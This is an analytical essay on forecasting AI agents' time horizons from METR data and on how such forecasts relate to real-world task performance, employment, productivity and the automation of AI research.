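Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that the 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the line on their graph. But that line, the only one most readers saw, contained an error. Compared with a central trajectory from the model they had meant to plot, the pace was 1.04. Whether this forecast failed therefore depends on which line it is judged against. Across all their quantitative predictions, they estimated that progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace,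 an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to update on a single new reading. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by December. She knew the 12-hour estimate was noisy, but noted that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

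Her first forecast now looks better than her revision. If the time horizon grows from November's 27 hours at METR's current rate, it will be about 35 hours at the end of December, inside her original range. Reaching 100 hours would take nearly two doublings in six weeks. The comparison is imperfect because METR measured the 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and the same agents might have scored higher on additional tasks like the old ones.

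*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, predicted that the doubling time of AI time horizons would return from about 3.5 months towards seven in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster pace to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which it said they could not keep doing for much longer. By November the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

| Forecast | Predicted | Reported |
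|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | About 7 hours by November 2026, on the seven-month trend | Up to 27 hours |
| *AI 2027* graph, April 2025 | 80% time horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | About 70 minutes in February 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November |

Of the three misses in the table, one was too low and two were too high, each by slightly less than two doublings. Two doublings take about seven months at the current rate. This record is respectable for a quantity that grew nearly thirtyfold in 20 months, and it supports using the trend to forecast time horizons about a year ahead.

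### From 27 hours to a working month

The number of months until agents reach a given time horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed. To get from 27 hours to 167, a month of working time, agents need

log₂(167/27) = 2.6 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about nine and a half months and ends in September 2027. At seven months per doubling, it takes about 18 months and ends around June 2028. Both dates are well before 2030, when METR originally expected month-long time horizons.

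If the best agents' true time horizon is half of 27 hours, the first date is 3.6 months later and the second is seven months later.

METR may be unable to confirm either date when it arrives. It would need tasks that take people well over a month, few of which would have a measured human time. Cotra also doubts that a time horizon still makes sense at that length. Teams routinely divide month-long projects among several people, which they couldn't sensibly do with the debugging of one failing test. She describes many long software projects as "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If she is right, copies of an agent that reliably does 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size, with some assigning the work and others doing it.

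She doesn't expect this to work completely, because dividing a six-month project into parts that people can do without knowing the wider picture might take two months. But it is one way the time horizon could suddenly start growing much faster.

### Why the AI Futures model gives such different dates

Forecasters call growth superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. There is a good argument that time horizons must eventually grow this way. An AI that could do everything people can would not fall to 50% success at any task length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity. But the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration would happen.

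The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model that forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model's original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would need. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

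One of its parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to METR (2026), changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified version that uses calendar time instead of effective compute shows why. Let the first doubling take 4 months and each later one take d times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

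4 × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) months

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median requirement for an Automated Coder was an 80% time horizon of one year. Reaching that from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes takes about 11 doublings.

| Factor d | Time for 11 doublings | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 74 months | April 2032 |
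| 1 (steady doubling) | 44 months | October 2029 |
| 0.9 | 27 months | May 2028 |
| 0.8 | 18 months | August 2027 |

If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9), the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, before steady doubling would bring it to one year. Yet the first two doublings take 7.6 months instead of 8, and that 12-day difference is far too small to detect given the width of METR's confidence intervals. Much of the forecast period would be over before there was enough data to distinguish the two paths.

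The time horizon required for automation is also a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo lowered it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Largely for these reasons, he moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The forecasters acknowledge the problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20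 for an Automated Coder. The calculation is

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. Dates from this method depend less on assumptions about acceleration but more on how much time AI saves today, which is very hard to measure. With a present uplift of 1.2, the upper end of what METR's second developer trial suggested, the same formula gives May 2029. METR thought that trial's figures were too low, so the truth may well lie between the two.

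Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates. Even so, their median dates in August ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. These forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as technically feasible.

### Naam's comparison with company data

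The second prediction is that agents with a given time horizon will do real tasks of that length. Naam tested this in November 2026 with data from OpenAI and Google on how agents perform in the companies' own research. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for the same companies' models were 33 and 41 times as long as those found in that research. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

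His most striking comparison used the best model from any company. Its projected time horizon for September 1 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal time horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

The first of three objections Naam answers is that the ECI may not be the right measure. This objection considerably weakens the larger ratios. The projected 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours almost equals the 50% time horizon that METR measured for the best public models in November, and 80% time horizons are normally much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a quarter of its 50% time horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6's was a tenth. Applying those fractions to 27 hours gives an 80% time horizon of 2.7 to 6.8 hours, or 14 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The conversion from the ECI probably exaggerated the gap several times over, but the gap is still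 large.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison. Naam couldn't include Anthropic because it has not released comparable data, and he urges it to do so. But such a lead could affect only the ratios of 133 and 177, because the ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's agents with projections for its own models.

The last objection is that test builders remove impossible tasks, while researchers try things that turn out not to work. We can estimate the effect from the success rates that OpenAI published for delegated tasks. We treat tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, then draw a logistic curve through the two points. For October 2026 this gives an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, the agents' 80% time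 horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes, which would explain a factor of nearly three. That assumption would also mean that no agent could succeed at more than 80% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers assign.

Differences in how the two data sets define a task probably explain more. METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and an agent passes if its final result satisfies the scoring program. OpenAI counted a delegated task as a success only if the agent finished without human intervention, so the agent would fail if a researcher stepped in halfway to clarify a vague request. A research laboratory also has scarce resources, heavy penalties for mistakes and other agents to deal with, which Transformer lists among the conditions that METR's tasks mostly lack.

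The human times may also differ, because METR times newcomers to the code, whereas OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows it. In METR's repository, newcomers took at least five times as long as maintainers. A fivefold difference would reduce the remaining gap from a factor of 14 to 34 to a factor of 3 to 7. However, that experiment covered only a few short problems, and the ratio may be much smaller on long tasks.

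Most of Naam's gap could therefore come from differences in definitions. The gap still matters to managers, because real work includes vague requests and impossible tasks. If a company wants to know how often its staff can hand a two-hour task to an AI without further involvement, OpenAI's records are a better guide than METR's suite.

### Does real-world performance grow more slowly?

A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing the rate of growth. At the current doubling time, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

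The same rough curve, applied to OpenAI's success rates for March and October, agrees with him at 80% but much less at 50%.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve but barely moved its upper end. Early in the year, commenters on *METR Time Horizons* had noticed a similar pattern in METR's chart, where the 50% time horizons of new models were rising faster than their 80% horizons. The 80% figures here extrapolate from tasks of over two hours to tasks of a few minutes, so they are very uncertain. Researchers also changed what they delegated between March and October, which affects both rows.

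Still, the table suggests why people inside the same company can have such different impressions of progress. In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a time horizon of 12 or 16 minutes, because the October curve also predicts that agents will finish about one in six tasks that take a human 24 hours. A researcher who picks suitable tasks and can tolerate the failures will see agents do several days' work, while one who needs 80% reliability can delegate only very short tasks.

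Results in one field can also fail to carry over to others. Epoch AI described an analysis that tested AI on chess, which would have given computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. The analysis relied on a speculative link between chess strength and thinking time, but chess programs did become superhuman without becoming useful for anything else. Modern agents are far more general, and METR found growing time horizons in several fields. Even so, the forecast for each kind of work should start from results on that work.

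### From tasks to jobs

Economists often analyse automation task by task. In the task-based model associated with Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, producing anything requires many tasks, and employers assign each one to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Automation takes tasks away from people, but it also lowers costs, which can increase sales and create more work in the remaining tasks. Over time, people also acquire new tasks. Employment can rise or fall depending on the relative size of these effects.

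To apply the model, researchers need to know which tasks AI can affect. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, introduced a widely used measure that counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. The paper estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. Like forecasts from METR's chart, this measure depends on judgements about time saved. Exposed workers won't necessarily be replaced, since they might do twice as much work or spend the spare time on something else.

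Acemoglu used exposure to estimate the effect on the whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI would affect about 20% of tasks, that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that doing so would cut their cost by about 14.4%. The gain in productivity over the decade is the product of the three:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7%

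The cost-saving estimate came from experiments with AI tools that are now several years old. If companies instead automated 80% of the exposed tasks and saved twice as much on each, the result would be about seven times as large. A forecaster can get almost any answer from the formula by choosing the inputs. The formula also omits tasks that AI makes possible for the first time.

Agents that work only through a computer can also automate only a limited share of tasks. Epoch AI cites an estimate that about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. An agent that could do all of them would transform office work but still leave most tasks to people or robots.

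### Why the remaining tasks can gain value

In many jobs, automating one task changes the value of the others, which adding up tasks doesn't account for. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of dependence in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the rest.

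Suppose a report worth $100,000 if perfect requires ten tasks, and a person does each at a quality of 0.9. The report is worth $100,000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about $35,000. If AI then does nine of the tasks at a quality of 0.99, the value rises to about $82,000. Before automation, improving the last task from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added about $1,900. Now it adds about $4,600, because the other nine tasks are done better. The person also has more time to spend on that task.

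Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this reasoning to AI and argue that exposure measures overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. A worker whose job is 90% automated might earn more than before.

The argument has two limits. Even if the last human task becomes more valuable, companies may need fewer people to do it. If one person can do the last task for ten reports, employment will fall unless customers want ten times as many reports. Workers also lose this protection abruptly when AI can do the last task well. Wages in the occupation could rise for years as automation advanced and then collapse, so rising wages would be poor evidence that the occupation was safe.

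### Radiology

Radiology is the standard example of predicting that a job will be automated because one of its tasks can be. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Reading scans seemed ideal for automation because it is digital and repetitive, and past diagnoses provided plenty of training data.

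US regulators cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. But in *The algorithm will see you now* (2025), Deena Mousa reported that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. Many products detected only one condition, and they were often less accurate at hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Insurers and regulators also made it hard to use the software without a doctor.

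Interpreting images is also only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cited a 2012 study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time on it. Their other work included talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software had taken over all the interpretation and radiologists had not needed to check its output, each could have handled about 1.6 times as many cases (1/0.64). Hospitals would have needed fewer radiologists only if demand for scans had grown by less than 56%.

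Radiology is a weaker guide to current agents than people often suggest. The early products were narrow classifiers, while today's models can read records, write reports and answer questions, so they could also take over some of the other 64%. Licensing and liability rules also protect radiologists' jobs in ways that they don't protect a marketing assistant's. Still, the case shows that Hinton could be roughly right about the technology and wrong about employment.

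### Employment and productivity in 2026

The time horizon should predict changes in employment best in software, but the evidence there is mixed. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) compared measures of agents' capabilities with measures of market activity. They found that time horizons had doubled about every 129 days since 2023 and that people were publishing far more software. They also cite 2026 research on job advertisements that found a weaker market for junior software roles, but caution that such advertisements also respond to general hiring conditions.

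Earlier payroll data gave similar evidence. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers in the same occupations did not see such a decline. We would expect this if agents were taking over the well-specified tasks that companies give to beginners, which are also the tasks most like METR's. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring in technology may explain part of the decline.

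Productivity gains are smaller when measured in finished products than in code. In another 2026 study that Malo and colleagues summarise, developers' use of AI tools was associated with smaller increases in projects and releases than in commits (saved changes to code). App marketplaces received more new applications, but total use did not rise to match. Another study found that an initial gain in development speed came with a lasting increase in code complexity.

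Customers have also kept buying commercial software. Its share of US investment rose, and so did the number of commercial installations that Malo and colleagues tracked. But 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey in May and June 2026 said their organisations had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build what they needed with coding agents. Nobody knows how much spending this displaced or whether the replacements work reliably. Both findings could be true if companies skip small purchases while spending more on large ones.

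Much larger effects could still come, because employers need time to learn what agents can do and most of the strong agents are less than a year old. But a forecaster who had predicted job losses directly from METR's chart would have expected software employment and purchasing to change much more by now.

### How such forecasts can be too low

Task suites leave out some work, which makes forecasts of automation too high. Other omissions make the forecasts too low, because human time measures one person working through one task, and agents don't have to work that way.

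Suppose a project has 20 independent pieces that would each take a person eight hours. One person would need four weeks. Twenty copies of an agent, each working five times as fast as a person, could attempt all the pieces in 1.6 hours. METR would count this as an eight-hour task done 20 times, so the agent wouldn't need a time horizon of 160 hours. If half the attempts failed but tests caught the failures, the copies could try again the same afternoon. Cotra cites a web browser, a C compiler and a large game that agents moved to a new platform. Each would have taken a person weeks or months, though measured time horizons were then about 12 hours. These tasks had unusually precise specifications, so they suggest what agents can do when someone has already decided exactly what to build.

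Cheap labour also makes new methods practical. Agents can document every decision or try ten designs and discard nine, which few employers would pay people to do. But agents are not always cheap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A company would pay that only for work it valued very highly.

Forecasters can also miss automation that removes the need for a task. In an example from Malo and colleagues, a company that pays for a professional image editor may use it only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files. An agent can replace that purchase by building a small tool for those three functions, even if it can't build the whole editor. A forecaster who assumes the change will come only when agents can match the whole editor would predict it much too late.

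Epoch AI notes that automation has historically required companies to reorganise their work. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The bigger gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of materials. A time study of the old layout would not have predicted those gains, because it would have measured how long each job took under a method that factories later replaced.

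Reorganisation does not always take decades. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, received 986 new questions in September 2026, about 99% fewer than in 2022. The decline began years before ChatGPT, and leaving a free website is easier than replacing a payroll system, which takes planning and carries risk. Still, a forecaster who assumed that habits always change slowly would have been badly wrong about Stack Overflow.

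### Fast and slow paths

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. On this view, the time horizon could keep doubling on schedule while employment changed slowly.

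The same month, the AI Futures forecasters moved in the opposite direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

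The forecasters took that finding to mean that AI assistance had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this for November. Either AI research may be speeding up dramatically or the estimate may be wrong, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that would help outsiders decide which. Several of the forecasters' new methods extrapolate from only a few months of data.

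Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why the finding would matter so much if it is right. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computers for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so the researchers must work the equivalent of four to nine times as fast. She raised this to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find. If better models then speed up the researchers further, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

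OpenAI's records are less dramatic. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reported that researchers' use of agents had risen about 900% since July and the amount of code they changed had also risen sharply, but the number of experiments each researcher ran had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's. Computing power may now limit the number of experiments, in which case faster programming can't help much. Researchers could also be running better experiments, which a count wouldn't show.

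The slow and fast forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because Lifland and colleagues predict when AI will be able to do white-collar work, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly address how quickly institutions will use it. Capability and adoption are hardest to separate at AI companies, because the people who build the agents also decide how to reorganise their own work around them. A hospital or an accounts department has to wait for a product, test it and work out who is responsible when it fails.
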